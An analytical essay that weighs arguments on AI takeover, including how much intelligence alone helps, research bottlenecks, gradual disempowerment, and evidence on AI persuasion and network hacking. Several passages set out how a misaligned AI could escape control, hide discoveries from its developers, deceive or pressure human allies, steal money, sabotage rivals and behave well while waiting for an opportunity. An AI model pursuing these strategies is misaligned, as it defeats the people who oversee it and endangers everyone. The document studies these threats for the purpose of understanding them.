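None of this evidence bears directly on quality superintelligence, so proponents of the idea often compare humans with other animals. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a single quantity and that more of it may not always bring more power. But they see a "clear and qualitative gap" between humans and chimpanzees, and think a similar gap could open between AI and us. If Bostrom is right that a fairly small gain in brain size and complexity made humans dominant, another gain of that size might put an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees.

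Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks this misreads how humans became powerful. She argues that people share their small discoveries and accumulate them over generations. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American of this century. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks and furniture from across the ocean. Bob can do this because he inherits what millions of people worked out before him and lives among millions of others who cooperate, though he is no cleverer than Alice. Grace says she has not read the standard book on this theory, but does not see how the theory could be false.

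There is good evidence that inherited knowledge matters a great deal. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had long lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others.

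However, chimpanzees raised in human homes absorb very little of the culture around them, and do not learn to read or repair cars. Learning a language and building on other people's ideas are themselves mental abilities, which humans have because their brains differ from those of chimpanzees. Bostrom similarly argues that even isolated bands of hunter-gatherers do things that no other animal can, although these bands also inherit the knowledge of many generations.

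The best explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is probably that some fairly small mental changes let humans accumulate knowledge, which then produced most of the difference. If so, the gap shows that a small change can matter enormously when it opens up a new way to improve, but it isn't evidence that every further increase in intelligence would have such an effect. AI systems can already use language, so they can't get the same benefit from acquiring it. There may be another such threshold above human intelligence, but nobody has identified one.

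The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even though von Neumann worked on it. Grace concludes that we should not expect a single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann to match the whole project, let alone better it, and this seems right. People who expect one AI to invent superior weapons may be comparing it with a single scientist when they should compare it with a society.

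She allows an exception for tasks that depend on the best individual rather than on combined effort. If no mathematician can solve a certain problem, humanity can't solve it either, and an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could surpass everyone at once. Many copies of an AI could also match humanity through combined effort. Even the 160,000 in the middle column of the table would outnumber the staff of the Manhattan Project, although they couldn't physically build the project's factories.

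Grace also questions whether people are as closely bunched in ability as the argument about weak correlations assumes. Chess programs took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to world-champion level in 1997. If AI crossed the human range as slowly in politics or military planning, people would have many years to notice and respond. But recent progress has been much faster in some subjects. Amodei writes that in the three years before his essay, AI went from struggling with primary-school arithmetic to starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

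### Would AI inherit human culture?

If accumulated knowledge is what made humans powerful, an AI that started without any would be in Alice's position. But a language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone uses it, so it starts with much of the knowledge available to Bob, including many things he never learned.

Grace points out that people learn not only from writing but also by copying habits and working alongside others, and that a factory holds knowledge its owner might be unable to write down. Much of what a machinist or a party organiser knows is probably unwritten. She thinks AI systems could learn in these ways too if people gave them the same opportunities, and guesses that AI would be better than humans at both absorbing knowledge and coordinating. If her guess is right, the cultural explanation is a reason to worry less about a lone AI but more about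 a large population of copies.

AI systems can also pass on what they learn, at least in a limited way. Before agents began translating Bun, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to convert common patterns in the code. Claude wrote the results into a guide, which the agents then followed. When agents kept writing long comments to excuse bad workarounds, Sumner added one rule telling the reviewers to reject them, and the agents stopped within hours. A company could rarely change the habits of all its human employees that fast.

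But current models mostly do not keep learning from experience as people do. Using a model doesn't change its parameters, so what one copy discovers is lost unless a person or an AI writes it down where other copies will read it, or the developer trains it into a later model. In the Bun project, a person did much of the work of noticing what had gone wrong and deciding what the agents should remember. A superintelligence would presumably do this for itself, and its knowledge might then build up much faster than ours, since a new copy needs no childhood or schooling.

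An AI would gain an advantage over humanity only from knowledge that humanity lacked. Grace expects AI systems to sell most of their intellectual work, so their discoveries would become available to everyone and the systems' human owners would keep the proceeds. She sees no more reason for an AI to build up its own private technology than for a household to do so.

That picture is reasonable for AI systems that follow instructions, but a misaligned one would have a motive to hide its best ideas. AI companies already hold back some of what they have. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were responsible for Anthropic's faster progress. For now, the company has this lead over the public. An AI that wanted its own lead would have to hide what it knew from the people who train and run it.

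## How much can thinking achieve without experiments and time?

An AI that hid its best ideas would still have to make them work. A new weapon, or a plan that depends on how governments react, can fail for reasons its designer never considered. If a superintelligence needed years of trial and error to get past such failures, people would have time to notice and respond, but they might have very little if it could get nearly everything right by thinking first.

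### What intelligence can't hurry

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei thinks extra intelligence helps little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could hold back even a very clever AI. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and factories take time to make machines. The second is missing data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better until they had a bigger accelerator. The third is chaos, which makes some systems hard for anyone to predict far ahead. The fourth is people, whose laws and habits slow things down. The fifth is physical law, which limits, for example, how fast signals can travel.

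Suppose a project needs n experiments, each of which depends on the one before. Each takes a time h to think through and a time e to carry out. A mind that thinks s times as fast as a person would finish in

time = n × (h/s + e)

If a project needs 20 experiments, and each takes a month of thought and a month in the laboratory, a human team would finish in 40 months. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still take 20 months. To finish much sooner than that, it would have to use fewer experiments or run them faster.

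Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. He thinks that more than half of the field's progress may come from about one major discovery a year, often made by the same few researchers. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, mostly for lack of ingenuity.

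He is even open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He expects an unavoidable delay while laboratories build equipment and run experiments in sequence, though a great many projects could go through that delay at the same time.

Amodei also expects the limits to loosen. An AI might, for example, find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. But he thinks that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what even much smarter systems add. A reader in the discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way round most of these bottlenecks. The objection is fair for slow laboratories and missing data, but less so for chaos or physical law. It also leaves open how long an AI would take to find a way round, which matters a great deal if people are trying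 to stop the AI.

Amodei was writing about AI that does what people want, and a misaligned AI would ignore some of the limits on his list. Clinical trials are slow partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(size of effect)², so a drug with ten times the effect needs about a hundredth of the patients. An attacker could look for large, obvious effects and would not have to prove that anything was safe. But an AI that had to hide would have far fewer laboratories than the whole field of biology.

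In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks that intelligence is not the main limit on economic growth today. Designers try something, watch it fail and change it, and he argues that no superintelligence could simulate real materials well enough to replace this process. That is too strong, because the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and checks its arsenal with computer simulations and smaller experiments. But those simulations rely on data from more than a thousand earlier explosions, so they are a poor guide to how well an AI could simulate something nobody has ever built.

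In Fukuyama's other example, the obstacle is people. An engineer at an AI company suggested that AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that we already know what a good water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, the finance minister has other priorities, and in some cities armed gangs make money by reselling water. He says a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

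But some people have overcome it. Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, in 1993, when the city was losing about 70% of its water to leaks and theft. Within about 15 years he had cut the losses to less than 10%. He needed great skill with people, but he also needed his office, political backing, foreign loans and a lot of time.

### Do long-term plans reward intelligence?

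In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. The world is so unpredictable, they said, that beyond a certain point in the future the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields. But they compare two imaginary companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be enormously useful to both companies, and the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over the human one.

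Their main illustration is the weather. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If e is the error in today's measurements, E is the largest error we can tolerate and d is the time an error takes to double, a forecast is useful for

range = d × log₂(E/e)

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. The real gain would be smaller, because the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest. A system can also be hard to predict even if we know its rules perfectly, because the only way to find out what it will do may be to work through every step. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility.

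This argument works against plans that require an AI to foresee everything, but few plans do. Physicists can't predict the turbulent gas in a fusion reactor far ahead, yet they hold it in place with magnets that a computer adjusts thousands of times a second. Fast corrections can make up for poor foresight. Stalin, for example, changed allies as events unfolded, and he only had to react better than his rivals. An AI that thought faster than people would be well placed to make such corrections.

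Barak and Edelman also use the Swedish test scores. They argue that if processing information well were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, and mostly they don't. That is weak evidence, since so few people score that high. The same data also count against their theory. Chief executives' average scores rose with firm size, from 5.8 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 6.2 in firms with 25 to 249 and 6.7 in larger ones. Running a larger firm presumably involves longer plans and more people, so we wouldn't expect this pattern if the theory were right.

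They also argue that AIs can be hard to train on long tasks. Suppose an AI gets a reward only if it completes a task of H steps, and each step has a chance q of leading to a dead end. The chance that it reaches the reward is (1 − q)^H. If q is 1%, the AI succeeds 37% of the time on a task of 100 steps, but only about once in 23,000 attempts on a task of 1,000 steps, which leaves it with almost nothing to learn from.

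When they wrote, reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding successful attempts, had achieved little outside games. AI companies now routinely use it to train models in mathematics and programming, and the agents that translated Bun worked for 11 days. So AI has made more progress on long tasks than the argument might have led us to expect. But a computer can check programs and proofs with little computation, which gives the AI rewards along the way. An AI could not practise taking over the world like this. It would have to rely on skills learned from other tasks, and we don't know how well they would carry over.

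One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. The reader is right about what they would have to prove, but the AI would also have to recognise the plan in advance, which is harder in a noisy world.

Extra intelligence also helps more on tasks with more room for improvement, which Grace calls "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none above competent play, since nobody can beat a competent player. Forks may already be 95% as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. Mental arithmetic had a lot of headroom, since people can hold only a few digits in their heads. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter also have a lot, but she doesn't think anyone knows.

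Contests are a special case, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. If one side has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent encounters, it has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. So an AI that could predict and plan only slightly better than people might still beat them fairly reliably, even if neither side could predict far ahead. But the encounters in a struggle for control would not be independent, and people might switch the AI off after a single loss. Grace also expects opponents to adapt. For example, she expects that people would soon get much better at resisting much better advertisements, and that a brilliant AI prosecutor would face a brilliant AI defence lawyer.

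Barak and Edelman argue that a misaligned AI would have to beat people who had powerful AI tools of their own. If those tools did most of the work that can be checked quickly, such as engineering, the misaligned AI's remaining advantage would be in long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect extra intelligence to help least.

### Could an AI skip most of the experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than we do. Kraus summarises their reasons, using biochemistry as the example. The AI would run advanced simulations and learn more than we do from existing data. It would design its technology with enough margin to work despite its remaining uncertainty, and it would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.

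Simulations, old data and safety margins all reduce n, the number of experiments in the formula, while faster laboratories reduce e, the time each one takes. If an AI that thought almost instantly could cut the 20 experiments to five and the month in the laboratory to a week, it would finish in five weeks instead of 40 months. For Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to work, the AI must be able to make large cuts in both numbers, but it doesn't have to succeed by thought alone. There is some evidence that such cuts are possible.

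Scientists do sometimes miss conclusions that their data already support. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with hardly any new observations. Yudkowsky went much further in *That Alien Message* (2008), claiming that a superintelligence watching webcam footage of a falling apple would have thought of general relativity by the third frame. Perhaps it would, but three frames would also fit a great many false theories, and like Amodei's particle physicists, it would lack the data to choose between them.

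AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a more recent example. It can often predict in minutes a shape that would take a laboratory months or years to work out. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. An AI may be able to skip many experiments in fields where people have collected that much good data, but in other fields it would have to collect the data itself.

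The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima before anyone had exploded one like it. Its makers had left a safety margin by choosing a simple, wasteful design that they were confident would work, whereas they tested the more intricate plutonium bomb beforehand. They still needed enormous plants and more than two years to produce enough uranium.

As for faster tools, Amodei notes that the cost of reading and writing DNA has fallen by several orders of magnitude in a couple of decades. Biologists can now do in a day what once took them years. An AI might make the next such improvement much sooner, but somebody would still have to use the old machines to build the new ones.

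Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of 1825 cavalry with a modern army also leaves out the difficulty of building things with old tools. Engineers in 1825 with complete plans for a modern tank would have had no suitable steel, oil refineries or electronics, and would have had to create those industries before they could build one. The plans would have saved them most of the research but little of the construction. However, they could have made better rifles and explosives within a few years, which might have been enough to beat a cavalry regiment.

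We can use Amodei's guess about progress in biology to estimate roughly how long an AI might take to gain a two-century lead. At ten years of progress per year, it would need 20 years. At the fastest pace he is open to, it would need only one or two, plus any initial delay. Weapons may develop at a different pace from biology, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the estimate depends on the assumed speed.

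An AI might also win with a much smaller lead than two centuries. In 1991 a coalition led by the United States routed the Iraqi army in a ground war of about 100 hours, although the designs of most Iraqi tanks were only a decade or two older. The coalition also had better training and complete control of the air. Better weapons don't always bring control, though. The United States had a larger technological lead over the Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in 2021.

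Kraus accepts that the methods Yudkowsky and Soares describe could make research much faster. He doubts that this would be enough to produce the technology in the book's story, in which an AI invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Inventing them might still be very hard, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. His doubt seems reasonable, since nobody has built such a factory and we can't say how many experiments it would take.

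Ajeya Cotra, whose report Karnofsky used, is more confident. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her forecast that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies" within a year or two. Her examples are molecular nanotechnology, which would build things almost atom by atom, and spacecraft that travel at nearly light speed. Epoch AI thinks people who make such forecasts should consider more carefully what it would take to build these technologies. This seems right, since we can infer little from how fast the agents could think about how quickly they could get materials, machines and test results.

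### What have AI systems achieved so far?

If Amodei is right about the limits, AI should improve fastest at work that is mostly thinking and has answers that are quick to check. Results from 2026 roughly fit this, although they measure things too different to put on one scale.

Mathematics has changed the most. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, so Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI released after finding errors in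 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But errors on that scale can't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

This shows that AI can go from failing almost completely at a very hard mental task to near-perfect scores in 14 months, which makes it hard to believe that progress generally slows down as AI approaches the level of the best humans. But the problems had definite answers that their authors knew, and the AI didn't have to choose a worthwhile question or do anything in the physical world. The result is good evidence about what a superintelligence could do in a field like codebreaking, but much weaker evidence about whether it could build a weapon.

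In software, AI's productivity gains shrink between writing code and reaching users. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, the figures for coding and releases would fit if coding made up about 36% of the work of producing a release. Even instant coding would then raise the number of releases by only 56%.

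That calculation assumes that the new releases were no bigger or better than the old ones, which may be wrong. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because people have limited time to try new programs, however good they are. The study does show that people can write far more code without finishing far more software. But human review probably causes part of the delay, as at Anthropic, and the study can't show how much of the gap would remain without that review.

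Forecasting is the most direct test of Barak and Edelman's view, since it requires judgement about a noisy world. In 2026 an AI system won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments in which people and AI systems predict events such as elections and economic figures. So AI can already compete with very good human forecasters over a few months. This counts against the idea that AI has no advantage in such judgements, but luck can affect the result of a single tournament a lot, and the winner may have been only slightly better than the runners-up.

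The win is also weak evidence about predictions several years ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect everyone to do about equally badly. And unlike a forecaster watching events from outside, an AI trying to take over would have to predict how people would respond to its own actions, including people trying to mislead it.

The evidence from biology is the most reassuring, but also the oldest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted standard virology tasks. Some could use the AI models of mid-2025, while the others had only the Internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the other group, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

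So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The models were also more than a year behind those of late 2026.

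Even a precise result would mainly have shown how well novices could follow an AI's advice. A superintelligence might explain things far better than the models of 2025, but it couldn't quickly give a beginner the manual skill that comes from years of practice. It would do better to direct experienced technicians or laboratory robots, if it could get control of them.

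## How could software gain control of money, people and machines?

An AI that knew what technicians and laboratory robots should do would still need a way to get them to do it. Rulers have needed followers to carry out their orders, money, and force to use against anyone who resisted. An AI would start with none of its own. It could take them against people's wishes, or people could hand them over because they found the AI useful.

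### Seizing money, allies and a base

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AIs could get what they lack through people, answering the common objection to AI takeover that software has no body and we could unplug it. They could earn money by trading on financial markets or developing new technology. They could recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them or making them genuine promises, such as better treatment once the AIs were in charge. They could then set up what he calls an "AI headquarters", a protected base for running servers, doing research and making military equipment.

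Karnofsky accepts that people could make things harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find some way to protect itself. An AI base might also become too dangerous to attack before people agreed on how serious the threat was, just as many fairly small countries are too dangerous to attack today. He calls this part of his argument speculative, and, like the rest, it is much stronger if the AIs act together.

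Sumner's figures for the translation of Bun imply that an agent cost about $10 an hour to run and got about a third as much done in that time as a good engineer. If clients paid $60 an hour for an engineer's work, an agent would earn about $20 an hour, enough to keep itself running and run a second agent. A population of agents that reinvested everything could therefore grow very fast at first. But 100,000 agents looking for programming work would soon drive down their own pay, and clients and banks would want to know who they were.

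The AI would also have to keep the money. Grace expects that AI systems generally won't receive wages, since they don't need pay as motivation, and that they may have no right to own property. A misaligned AI would therefore need to steal or find people willing to hold money for it.

Karnofsky also considers a world that restricts human-level AI to a tiny share of its computers. He thinks this might be even more dangerous in some ways, because an AI that got loose could copy itself onto the remaining hardware and would have few rivals. But an escape would also be less likely, because there would be far fewer AIs and people could watch each one more closely. We can't tell which effect would be larger.

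In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI seizing control. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which escapes the company's control and runs in secret on 2,000 chips. Over the following months, its copies earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, take remote jobs and sabotage rival AI projects. Sable still needs people to maintain its data centres, so it does not kill everyone yet. It causes a pandemic that people can treat only with its help, and they give it every available chip and let robots replace the workers who have died. Three years after its training, Sable learns how to improve itself without changing its goals, and it quickly becomes a superintelligence that no longer needs people.

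Sable gains most of its power before it is a superintelligence. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario to show how many options an escaped AI would have. They present only the ending as a prediction.

An AI would be much more likely to take over if it had several ways to complete each stage of the takeover. Suppose there are five stages, and the AI has one method for each, with a 50% chance of success. It would complete all five about 3% of the time. With four independent methods for each stage, it would succeed about 72% of the time, since (1 − 0.5⁴)⁵ ≈ 0.72. But, as with repeated attempts at conquest, one failure would alert people, so the true chance could be much closer to 3%.

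In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander complains that the plot is needlessly dramatic. He worked on *AI 2027*, another story about superintelligence, in which people gradually give a misaligned AI control of the economy because doing so makes economic sense. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who said nobody would be foolish enough to connect such an AI to the Internet or a factory. Alexander expects investors to compete to build automated factories for it.

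### Why people might hand over control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI planned to seize it. Firms would give AI systems more authority because those systems made better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and prices. A firm that insisted on human approval at every step would lose business to one that didn't. AI workers would also be cheaper to add than human ones. As people came to expect AI to do a certain kind of work, fewer would learn to do it, which would make the AI harder to replace.

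States would face similar pressure from other states. A government that relied on human officials and soldiers might fall behind a rival that automated both. Rulers would have another reason to automate, because AI systems that remained under control would not take bribes, build their own followings or refuse orders out of conscience.

The need for human workers currently protects people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms therefore have to produce much of what ordinary people want. Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't ignore them completely. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies might be even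 less responsive.

Soldiers can also refuse to act. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but they gave up within three days, partly because troops would not attack the crowd defending the Russian parliament. An automated army would refuse such orders only if someone had designed it to.

Grace points out that corporations, like the AI systems people worry about, pursue goals that differ from humanity's and can do far more than any individual. If that were enough to take over the world, she argues, corporations should have done so already. One explanation she considers is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them somewhat. A fully automated firm would lack that restraint, so the history of ordinary corporations is weaker evidence that such a firm would be safe.

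Patel's prediction that automated firms will win "in normal capitalist ways" weakens his own argument that power comes from authority and trust rather than cleverness. If both the prediction and the argument are right, an AI would not need to persuade anyone to follow it. Managers would give it authority over one decision after another and trust it because its earlier decisions had made money. The law might still require a human director to sign the contracts, but this would be a weak check on the AI if the director always followed its advice and no longer knew enough to question it.

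People have lost power this way before. In the seventh century the Merovingian kings of the Franks increasingly left government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. The kings kept their title for generations, while the mayors commanded the armies and gave out land. In 751 one of the mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the last Merovingian and took the throne. Like any ruler, he needed authority and trust, and his family had already acquired them by doing the king's work.

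Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on government payments, but have less and less say in what happens. In the worse one, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either would count as defeat if people could never regain control. But if a few human owners kept control of the AI systems, everyone else would have lost to those owners rather than to AI.

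The argument also depends on AI progress continuing while people lose influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking this for granted. The criticism is fair, because people who were losing their jobs could still vote and demand limits on AI. In response to a similar point, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence voters and governments. They may be right, but tobacco companies, which they give as an example of successful lobbying, eventually lost much of their influence in many countries.

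People might also be able to keep the most important decisions for themselves without losing much. Grace points out that somebody with good AI tools may be nearly as capable as an AI that acts on its own. She expects independent AI to have the greatest advantage in work that requires quick reactions. Consulting a tool takes little time compared with planning a new factory or negotiating a treaty. But quick reactions matter a great deal in war, so armies may find it harder than firms to keep people in charge.

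A misaligned superintelligence would probably gain control both by being given it and by seizing it. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful before misaligned systems act. An AI that already ran much of the economy would have much less left to seize.

### Can AI win people over?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. The team, which includes several people from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else.

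To find people who could beat the AI, the researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth back. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows the average change in opinion compared with the neutral chat, and how much further the AI moved people, both in percentage points.

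| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament players | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved slightly, possibly by chance.

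The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So these systems were faster than the best human persuaders but probably not more skilled, though a superintelligence might be both.

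In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with a professional canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but here they could communicate only by text.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating, made about four and a half months after the original conversations.

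Getting a stranger to give away 21p is very different from getting them to betray their country or employer. But an AI wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If it talked to ten million people and only one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 allies, and it could keep talking to them so that the effect didn't fade. Nearly ten million people would refuse, though, and some would report the conversation. Persuasion on this scale is therefore better suited to requests that most people consider harmless, such as for a larger budget or fewer checks on the AI's work.

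Grace imagines a world where people distrust AI systems and deny them property, votes and pay, but can't stop them from speaking. She thinks there would be a constant risk that the systems would persuade people to hand over power by making moving claims of oppression. The experiments make this risk more believable, though they tested arguments about British policy, in which people had little personal stake.

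### Can AI take control of computers?

An AI that could break into computers might gain money and machines without persuading anyone. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' ability to break in by having them attack simulated company networks. One simulation requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

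By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the simulation in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in three of ten, according to a later AISI report. With so few attempts, the newer version's improvement could easily be luck, since a rise at least that large would happen about 18% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts, so some of the improvement was probably real.

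Separate tests of shorter hacking problems show that this ability has grown quickly. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of the problems AISI classed as expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated networks had no active defenders and no security monitoring. A real company might notice the attack partway through and stop it. The tests therefore show that AI can carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, but they don't measure how often it would succeed against active defenders.

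A break-in gives an attacker control of only what the owner has connected to the network. In a bank that could be a lot of money, although banks can often reverse fraudulent payments. In a factory where people do most of the work, the attacker could halt production but couldn't easily make anything new. Hacking will therefore become more useful to an AI as people connect more machines that can work without human operators.

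### Robots and weapons

Robots are still far from replacing human labour. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers in the world. Most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by July 2025, but it employed about one and a half million people, partly because robots were still poor at handling unfamiliar objects.

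Humanoid robots could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Manufacturers probably shipped fewer than 20,000 of them in 2025, and many were used for research or demonstrations rather than useful work. If shipments started at 20,000 in 2025 and doubled every year, they would pass ten million a year in 2034. A superintelligence might speed this up by designing better robots, but somebody would still have to build the factories.

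Armed forces already let software control some weapons and aircraft. By 2025 small drones were causing a large share of the casualties in Ukraine. People steered most of them, but some could use software to follow a target after jamming cut the link to the pilot. In 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 in mock combat against a human pilot, with safety pilots on board. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

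Human control can become a formality even where the rules require it. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system to suggest people as bombing targets in Gaza. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each suggestion before approving it. The Israeli military disputed the report and said its analysts checked every target independently. If the officers were right, people formally authorized each strike, but the software made much of the decision.

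Governments can also decide not to delegate. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was only a statement, with no means of enforcement, but it shows that two rivals can agree to keep a decision in human hands when both see the danger in giving it up.

### What would still hold an AI back?

Lack of trust is one obstacle. Grace argues that AI systems are at a serious disadvantage as employees because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. Even a loyal AI would be worth less to an employer who couldn't confirm its loyalty. She thinks employers may prefer people using simpler AI tools wherever trustworthiness matters, unless an independent AI is much better at the work.

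How well this protects us depends on who would bear the loss. Suppose an AI saves a firm g a year, and there is a chance p each year that it betrays the firm and costs it L. The firm gains on average by using the AI if

g > p × L

A firm that employs an AI has good reason to guard against ordinary theft or sabotage, which would hurt the firm itself. But if the AI joined a takeover, the firm would bear only a tiny part of the harm, so it might reasonably accept a risk that would be terrible for humanity as a whole. A misaligned AI waiting for a better opportunity would also behave well in the meantime, and a long record of good behaviour would lead employers to trust it.

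Owners can also withdraw the authority they have given an AI. A company can cancel an AI's access to its accounts in minutes, which is much easier than deposing a king. Doing without the AI afterwards is harder. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most businesses recovered within days, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. If AI ran the airlines and few people remembered how to do the work, switching it off would cause far more disruption and recovery would take much longer.

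An AI would find it harder to do without electricity, chips and repairs. Most power grids would probably fail within days or weeks without operators and repair crews. Making advanced chips is even more complicated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys parts from about 5,000 suppliers. To build more hardware, an AI would have to keep this network running or replace it.

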